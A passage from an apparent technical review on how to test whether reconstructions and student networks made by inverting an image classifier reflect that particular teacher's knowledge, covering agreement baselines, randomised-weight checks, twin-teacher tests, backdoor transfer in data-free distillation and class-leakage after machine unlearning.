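In neuroscience, overlap between training and test images has had a much larger effect. Researchers scan a person's brain activity while the person looks at photographs, then try to reconstruct each photograph from the scan. Recent methods first translate the activity into the numerical features that CLIP would compute for the picture or its caption. A text-to-image model then generates a picture from these features, and the result is often very realistic.

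Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, examined two such methods and the dataset on which both had done well. The dataset has about 30,000 recordings per person, but the pictures fall into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis. The researchers found training pictures with a similar subject, and even a similar layout, for the test pictures they checked.

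When Shirakawa and colleagues left a whole group of images out of training, the accuracy of matching predicted features to the right group was often 0%, below the 2.5% expected by chance. They also tried both methods on a dataset designed to avoid overlap between training and test images. The resulting pictures still looked realistic but were much less accurate, and even simple geometric shapes came out as realistic pictures of something else. An older method without a text-to-image model did well on both datasets.

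Part of the explanation is mathematical. The translation step is a linear regression, and its prediction for a new recording is

ŷ = Σ_i m_i y_i

where y_i is the feature vector of the i-th training picture and the weights m_i depend on the recording. If the training pictures have the features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), no choice of weights gives a third value other than 0. The method can only mix what was in the training set, and if the training pictures form a few tight groups, it works much like a classifier that picks a group. The text-to-image model then supplies a convincing giraffe.

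Selecting which pictures to show can make the results look even better. One of the original studies generated five pictures for each test picture and showed the one that resembled it most. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the brain recordings so that they no longer contained information about what the person had seen, and choosing the closest of five pictures still produced convincing examples.

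The recordings still seem to contain more than the group. *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (2023) used recordings from the same dataset to identify which of 982 pictures a person had seen. It was right 93.2% of the time for one person, even though the candidates included more than a dozen pictures of zebras. But the test doesn't show that the method could draw the right zebra, or that it would work for subjects missing from the training data.

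The parallel with neural networks is closest for methods that use a strong image generator. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, describes how the output drifts towards the generator's typical picture of a class when brain activity has less influence, but stays just as realistic. A class image from a strong generator could drift in the same way when the classifier has less influence. The parallel is weaker for student networks trained on reconstructions, because they have to classify real photographs and can't succeed by producing a plausible picture.

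### Students that already have good features

A student may also do well because it needs to learn very little. Suppose its features already sort photographs into ten clean groups, one for each class, and it only has to learn which name belongs to which group. There are 10! (about 3.6 million) ways to assign the names, so the reconstructions have to supply only log₂(10!), or about 22 bits. One rough image per class could be enough, as long as it falls into the right group. Even 1,000 classes would require only about 8,500 bits, or roughly a kilobyte.

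Real features don't sort photographs so neatly, but those of pre-trained networks come quite close. Li and colleagues list the ImageNet accuracy of several networks that learned most of their features in other ways.

| Network | Earlier training | What it learned from ImageNet labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | All its weights | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50 (MoCo v3) | ImageNet photographs without labels | Last layer only | 74.6% |
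| Large vision transformer (SWAG) | 3.6 billion Instagram pictures | Last layer only | 85.7% |
| CLIP, three versions | Pictures with captions | Nothing; it received the class names | 72.7–77.9% |

The second row shows how accurate a network can be when it learns its features without labels. The ResNet-50's accuracy was just 1.5 points lower when only its last layer, which has about 2 million of its 25 million weights, was trained with labels. But the features aren't entirely generic, because they were learned from the same photographs, and the last layer still learned from more than a million labelled examples.

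A student network's downstream accuracy can come from pre-training instead of the images it was trained on. Yin and colleagues' student reached 73.8% on ImageNet after training on DeepInversion images. Pre-training can't explain that result, or Frank and Davis's, because both students started from scratch. If Yin and colleagues' student had started from CLIP's weights, its accuracy would have been no evidence that it had learned anything from the images, because CLIP does about as well from the class names alone.

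Generic features from a surrogate's earlier training may explain part of the knowledge extraction scores for inverted faces. In one of the tests by Yu and colleagues, the surrogate had already been trained on celebrity faces, so it may have been able to distinguish many of the people before it was trained on any reconstructions.

Pre-trained features can also introduce artefacts. The MoCo v3 network's accuracy on cartons rose by 44 points when Li and colleagues added the watermark, slightly more than the ordinary ResNet-50's. Bykov and colleagues trained a new last layer on top of a frozen ImageNet network for a different set of photographs, and some of the new classes also responded to Chinese characters. Ignoring the 0.5% of features most sensitive to watermarks greatly reduced the effect. A pre-trained student that relies on a watermark may therefore have started with a watermark detector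 rather than learned one from the teacher's reconstructions.

Features can be useful even if they don't come from photographs. A network that learns to tell computer-generated patterns apart needs detectors for edges and textures, and those also respond to photographs. Even random features can help. Suppose a two-pixel image belongs to class A if both pixels are equal and to class B if they differ. No weighted sum of the pixels separates (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0). Now add a hidden unit with arbitrary weights:

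h = max(0, 0.7x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 0.9)

The random unit h is 0.4 for (1, 1) and 0 for the other three images. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 5h is then 0 for both images in class A and 1 for both in class B. Only the last layer had to learn anything about the classes. With thousands of random units, that layer can form much more complicated boundaries in the same way.

A classifier can recognise most handwritten digits with few or no hidden features. Pattichis and colleagues' single-layer classifier, which had none, was at least 91.5% accurate. Wallace used a digit network to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8", and trained a student network on the pictures with these hard labels. The student scored 91.04% on real digits, or 94.5% after Wallace adjusted the clothing pictures to match the digits' average brightness and contrast. A student that scores 95% on MNIST may therefore have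 learned only a little about digits from its training images.

CIFAR-10 is harder, but its ten classes are so different that colour, background and texture help a lot in telling them apart. This may be why abstract graphics with a teacher's labels worked so much better for CIFAR-10 than for breeds of cats and dogs. To tell two similar breeds apart, a student needs to know which small differences matter, and it can't learn that from generic features. If a student trained from scratch on reconstructions with hard labels reached high accuracy on such a task, that would be much better evidence that the reconstructions contain specific knowledge of the classes.

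## How can one tell knowledge of this network from knowledge of the task?

The best evidence is whether the student repeats the teacher's mistakes, since a faithful reconstruction should pass these on along with the correct answers. Any source of correct information about the classes can raise the student's accuracy, such as an image generator, a model given the class names or the student's own pre-training. But none of these would make the student label a particular husky a wolf just because the teacher does.

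A student can even score higher on accuracy by disagreeing with its teacher. Frank and Davis's student for satellite images was 0.65 percentage points more accurate than its teacher, so the two must have disagreed on at least 0.65% of the test photographs.

### How much agreement is a lot?

Suppose two networks sort photographs into ten classes, each is 90% accurate, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 of the photographs and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1. If each picks one of the nine wrong classes at random, they pick the same one a ninth of the time, so the share of photographs on which they agree is

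0.81 + 0.01/9 ≈ 81.1%

Agreement with its teacher on 81% of photographs is therefore no evidence that a 90% accurate student has learned anything particular to that teacher.

Real errors are not independent, because some photographs are hard for every network and networks trained on the same data learn many of the same shortcuts. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 networks on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Two such networks, each about 95% accurate, would disagree on about 9.3% of photographs if their errors were independent, but they disagreed on 4.5%. They had the same starting weights and differed only in the order of their training data, so fully separate networks might disagree a little more. Still, the proper baseline for a student is the agreement between two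 networks trained separately on real data, which can be far higher than the formula predicts.

The baseline also depends on accuracy. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* with three unrelated networks that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. To allow for this, they train another student in the same way from a different teacher and measure how often it agrees with the original teacher. If it agrees about as often as the original teacher's own student does, that student's agreement reflects general competence.

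If *A* is the student's agreement with its teacher and *B* is the baseline, a convenient summary is

(*A* − *B*) / (1 − *B*)

which is 0 for a student that is no closer to the teacher than a separate network would be, and 1 for a perfect copy.

### Accurate students that disagree with their teachers

A student network can copy most of its teacher's mistakes if the task is simple. Stanton and colleagues trained a small teacher network on only 200 handwritten digits, and it reached 84% to 86% accuracy. They then trained a student of the same design on the teacher's soft labels for the 60,000 MNIST training digits and a much larger collection of handwritten characters. The student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test digits. Since the teacher was wrong on at least 14% of them, the student must have copied more than nine tenths of its mistakes.

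Students matched their teachers much less closely on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-56 student stayed below 80% agreement with a ResNet-56 teacher, even with extra images from a generator. Adding those images raised the student's agreement but lowered its accuracy. When the teacher averaged the predictions of five networks, the best agreement was 86%, and students trained on a different teacher often agreed with this one nearly as well.

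The students had enough capacity to do better. In a test with smaller networks, a student that started from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights ended up agreeing with the teacher on nearly all the training images. Training from purely random weights didn't find that solution. When the researchers altered the training images heavily, a student agreed with its teacher on only 60% of them. Low agreement therefore doesn't show that the images or labels lacked information about the teacher, because the student may have failed to learn it.

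Mason-Williams and colleagues added a control that contains no information about the teacher. They replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, and trained students on these together with the true labels. On SVHN, the best of these students reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 95.4% for the best students of the real teacher. The lowest disagreement with the teacher was 4.2% of photographs for both kinds of student. Even the small improvement over the 4.5% baseline is therefore not by itself evidence that students copied the teacher.

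The teacher had a clearer influence in an experiment on Tiny ImageNet, where the teachers had trained on heavily altered photographs and still misclassified about 16% of their training images. Students agreed with their teacher 86.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% for separate networks, which closed about 31% of the gap to full agreement. Their accuracy was only slightly higher, at 64.2% compared with 64.0%. Agreement was about 12 points higher on the photographs the teacher got wrong. Since the overall difference was 6 points, agreement must have been only about 3 points higher on the photographs the teacher got right.

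Mason-Williams and colleagues regard this imbalance as a safety problem, since the students take on more of the teacher's errors than of its correct behaviour. Part of the imbalance is probably a ceiling effect, because good networks already agree on most photographs that the teacher classifies correctly. The imbalance helps to tell knowledge of the teacher from knowledge of the task because it appears where the two lead to different answers, though accuracy barely reflects it.

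Teachers trained on unaltered Tiny ImageNet photographs passed on almost nothing to their students. These teachers had learned 99.98% of their training images, so their labels for those images were probably close to the hard labels the students already had. Students trained on reconstructions might show more of the teacher's influence, because the teacher has not memorised the reconstructions. Similarly, Stanton and colleagues found that students agreed more with the teacher, but were less accurate, when they learned from real photographs it had not trained on.

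Later papers disagree about how closely a student's performance is related to its agreement with its teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students gaining more from distillation also agree more with their teachers, though never perfectly, across several datasets and amounts of data. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak relationship.

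### Randomising the teacher

One can also test how much a reconstruction depends on what the network has learned by destroying that learning and repeating the procedure. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* for methods that map the influential pixels in a photograph. They either replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, or trained a new network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. If the map for a photograph stays the same, it can't depend on anything the original network learned about the classes.

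Guided Backprop produced almost the same maps after the network's weights were randomised. These maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. With some other methods, people could still make out the bird in the photograph after several layers had been randomised, although the signs of the pixel values no longer matched the original map. Adebayo and colleagues therefore warn against judging the test by eye.

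*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied the random-weights check to a form of class visualisation that starts from a photograph. The search changed a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards one of four bird classes. As more layers were randomised, the picture drifted towards seemingly random targets, and eventually it stopped changing. The method passed the check, at least in this example, but this is only modest evidence for it, since an image can depend on the weights and still give a wrong idea of the cues the network uses.

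The check is especially important when a method reconstructs a photograph from the activity it produced in the network. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) raised the question of whether untrained networks could also be used for visualisation. If a single layer multiplies an image by a random matrix with at least as many outputs as inputs, one can almost always recover the image exactly by solving the equations. A clear reconstruction may therefore show only that the network preserved the image.

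When researchers test this by training a student network, they have to be careful about what they randomise. If an untrained teacher both makes the images and labels them, the student will fail because the labels have nothing to do with the real classes, so the failure doesn't show whether the original images mattered. Researchers can learn more by making the images with an untrained network and having the intact teacher label them. If the student still does well, the teacher's labels are enough. A stricter version gives each image a hard label for the class the search targeted. If a student trained from scratch then does better than guessing, something outside the teacher, such as a text-steered image generator, must have supplied the class.

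A teacher trained on shuffled labels is a better control for methods such as DeepInversion. Such a teacher still stores realistic statistics about photographs but has learned nothing general about what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so any drop in the student's accuracy would be due to the missing class knowledge. Torp and colleagues ran this control for face inversion by shuffling the names on the training photographs, and the attack failed.

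Some of a student's ability can survive randomisation for other reasons. In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained students to match the outputs of an untrained network on CIFAR-10 photographs. They froze each student and trained one new layer on top with the true labels. With a ResNet-18, this gave 46.0% accuracy, compared with 35.5% for the untrained teacher's own features and 39.0% for raw pixels. Students trained on random inputs instead of photographs learned much worse features. A study that evaluates students by adding a layer trained on true labels should therefore use students of a random teacher as the baseline, because chance accuracy is too low.

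### Two teachers with different cues

A twin-teacher test can show whether two networks use the same cues, which agreement on ordinary photographs can't. It compares two teachers that are equally accurate on ordinary test images but rely on different cues, to see whether their reconstructions and their students differ in the same way as the teachers do.

Telling stars from moons would make a good test. A researcher could train one teacher on images in which only shape predicts the class, and another on images in which only position does. Both would do well on ordinary images, where shape and position go together. The researcher would then invert both with the same method, prior and starting noise. The first teacher's image for "star" should show a star, with no preferred position. The second teacher's should show something of any shape in the corners where stars usually appear.

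The students then classify images in which the cues conflict, such as a star in the corner where moons usually appear. Let *a* be the share of these images that the first teacher's student classifies by shape, and *b* the same share for the second teacher's student. If each student has learned its teacher's cue perfectly, *a* − *b* is 1. If both students classify 90% of the images by shape, *a* − *b* is 0, and their preference for shape must come from their design or the prior.

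Parts of this test have been done. Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers on shuffled, recoloured or blurred photographs. The same generator produced correspondingly different images for each classifier. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained two networks on the same composite images, one to name the shape and one to name the digit. Maps of the influential pixels highlighted the object each network had been trained to name.

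Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, searched directly for images on which two classifiers disagree. For a class *y*, they used Stable Diffusion to find an image *x* that maximises

p_f(y|x) − p_g(y|x)

where *f* and *g* are the two classifiers. With an adversarially trained vision transformer as *f* and a standard one as *g*, the objects kept their shapes but lost most of their texture and looked like cartoons. The adversarially trained network still recognised them with confidence, and the standard one did not. The prior was the same for both networks, so it can't explain why they reacted differently.

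They also checked some findings on photographs. Their synthesised images suggested that a classifier based on CLIP would label a waffle "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". The classifier made the same mistakes on real pictures of these scenes. These correct predictions are good evidence that the synthesised images are faithful to the classifier's behaviour.

The closest experiment on student networks is in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, by Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022). They trained a teacher on photographs with randomly altered colours, and it gave the same answer before and after a colour change for 92.5% of test photographs. The figure was 71.3% for a student trained without a teacher. It was 82.1% for a student that learned from the teacher's outputs, which made up about half of the difference although this student was not trained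 on recoloured photographs. Students of a teacher without the colour training scored considerably lower, so the effect came from that particular teacher. But all the students with a teacher also learned from real photographs and true labels.

The same study found that students also inherit some of the teacher's weaknesses. Adversarial images made to fool a ResNet-50 teacher fooled a separate network 44.2% of the time and the teacher's students 48% to 52% of the time. In a similar test with another pair of designs, images made to fool an unrelated network fooled both kinds of student about equally often.

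Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) come closer to testing reconstructions in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*. They planted a different trigger in each of ten CIFAR-10 teachers. Students that learned from 10,000 clean photographs did not inherit the triggers. Three methods that don't use the original data passed on between three and eight of the ten triggers, with success rates above 90%. The students' accuracy on clean photographs was similar, so it did not reveal this difference.

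Two of those methods synthesise images on which teacher and student disagree, and such images can contain something like the trigger. The third uses crops of a single unrelated picture, as Asano and Saeed did, so the teacher's labels can pass on a trigger without synthesised images. No published experiment seems to have run the full twin-teacher test, with equally accurate teachers, hard labels and students that see only reconstructions.

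Different reconstructions don't prove that two networks treat photographs differently. Geirhos and colleagues built several networks to mislead visualisation. In one of them, all 512 units in a layer produced nearly the same visualisation, though the network's accuracy on photographs had not changed. Nobody would expect ordinary training to produce such a network, however.

### Finding out what a network has forgotten

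Reconstructions can reveal something about a particular network even if they mean nothing to people. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of certain data from a trained network, for instance after a person asks a company to delete their photographs. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone with only the network after unlearning could tell which class had been removed.

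For each class, they searched from several random starting points for an input that the network assigns to that class, using the same kinds of smoothness and size penalties as DeepInversion, and kept the best result. The inputs looked almost like random noise. The network was highly confident about the inputs for classes it still knew, but its highest probability was clearly lower for a forgotten class. One version of the attack flags every class whose probability is more than a chosen number of standard deviations below the average. If nine classes reach 0.99 and one reaches 0.60, the average is 0.951 and the standard deviation is 0.117, so a limit of two standard deviations flags only the last class.

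When one of the ten classes had been forgotten, the attack correctly identified whether a class was forgotten for 98.5% of classes, averaged over four datasets and five unlearning methods. Zheng and colleagues compare this with 50% for guessing, but that baseline is too low, because always answering "not forgotten" would be right 90% of the time. The attack is still clearly better than 90%, but a second version, which has access only to the network's outputs, is worse, at 77% to 78%.

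With three classes forgotten, the constant answer scores 70%, the full attack 89% to 91% and the outputs-only version 74% to 76%. On SVHN, the full attack failed once the network had forgotten more than four classes. The flagging rule may be partly to blame. If *k* of ten classes share the same low probability, that probability is √((10 − *k*)/*k*) standard deviations below the average, which is 3 for one class but only 1 for five. The inverted inputs might still contain the information even when the rule cannot extract it.

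A network's accuracy on the remaining classes would not have revealed which class it had forgotten. On CIFAR-10, that accuracy was 75.3% before unlearning and 77.6% after retraining without the class. But the evidence is the network's response to the noise inputs, and a person looking at them could not have named the missing class.

### Which control exposes which explanation?

Each rival explanation of a student's accuracy predicts a different result in at least one control experiment.

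| Rival explanation | Control | Result if the rival is right | Result if the reconstructions carry the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's labels carry the knowledge | Train another student on unrelated images with the same kind and number of labels | Both students do equally well | The student trained on reconstructions does better |
| The images contain patterns people can't see | Blur the reconstructions slightly and train again | Accuracy drops sharply | Accuracy mostly survives |
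| The student uses a dataset artefact | Remove the artefact from test photographs, or add it to other classes | The student's answers follow the artefact | The student's answers follow the object |
| The student already had generic features | Train the student from random weights | Accuracy drops sharply | Accuracy stays high |
| An outside image model supplied the classes | Make the images with an untrained teacher and label them with the intended classes | The student still recognises real photographs | The student does no better than guessing |
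| The student knows the task, not this teacher | Compare agreement with that of separately trained networks, and use twin teachers | Agreement matches the baseline, and the twins' students are alike | Agreement is higher, especially on mistakes, and the students differ as their teachers do |

Even if the rival explanation in the second or third row is correct, the images may still match the teacher network, because it may have learned the same pattern or artefact. Blurring could also lower accuracy for an unrelated reason, because it makes images less like photographs.

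The main studies ran several of these controls. Yin and colleagues compared their synthesised images with photographs from another collection that the same teacher had labelled. Frank and Davis, Asano and Saeed, and Qin and colleagues varied the images while keeping informative labels. Nikolaidis and colleagues used hard labels and no outside image model, and showed their images to people. Ilyas and colleagues separated hidden patterns from visible content by changing the labels and using adversarially trained networks. He and colleagues removed the text descriptions from their method to see how much they contributed.

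None of the student experiments seems to have included images from a randomised teacher, or to have compared the agreement between teacher and student with that between separately trained networks. That comparison would have required only one more network trained on the real data, because the researchers already had the teacher's and student's predictions on the test photographs.
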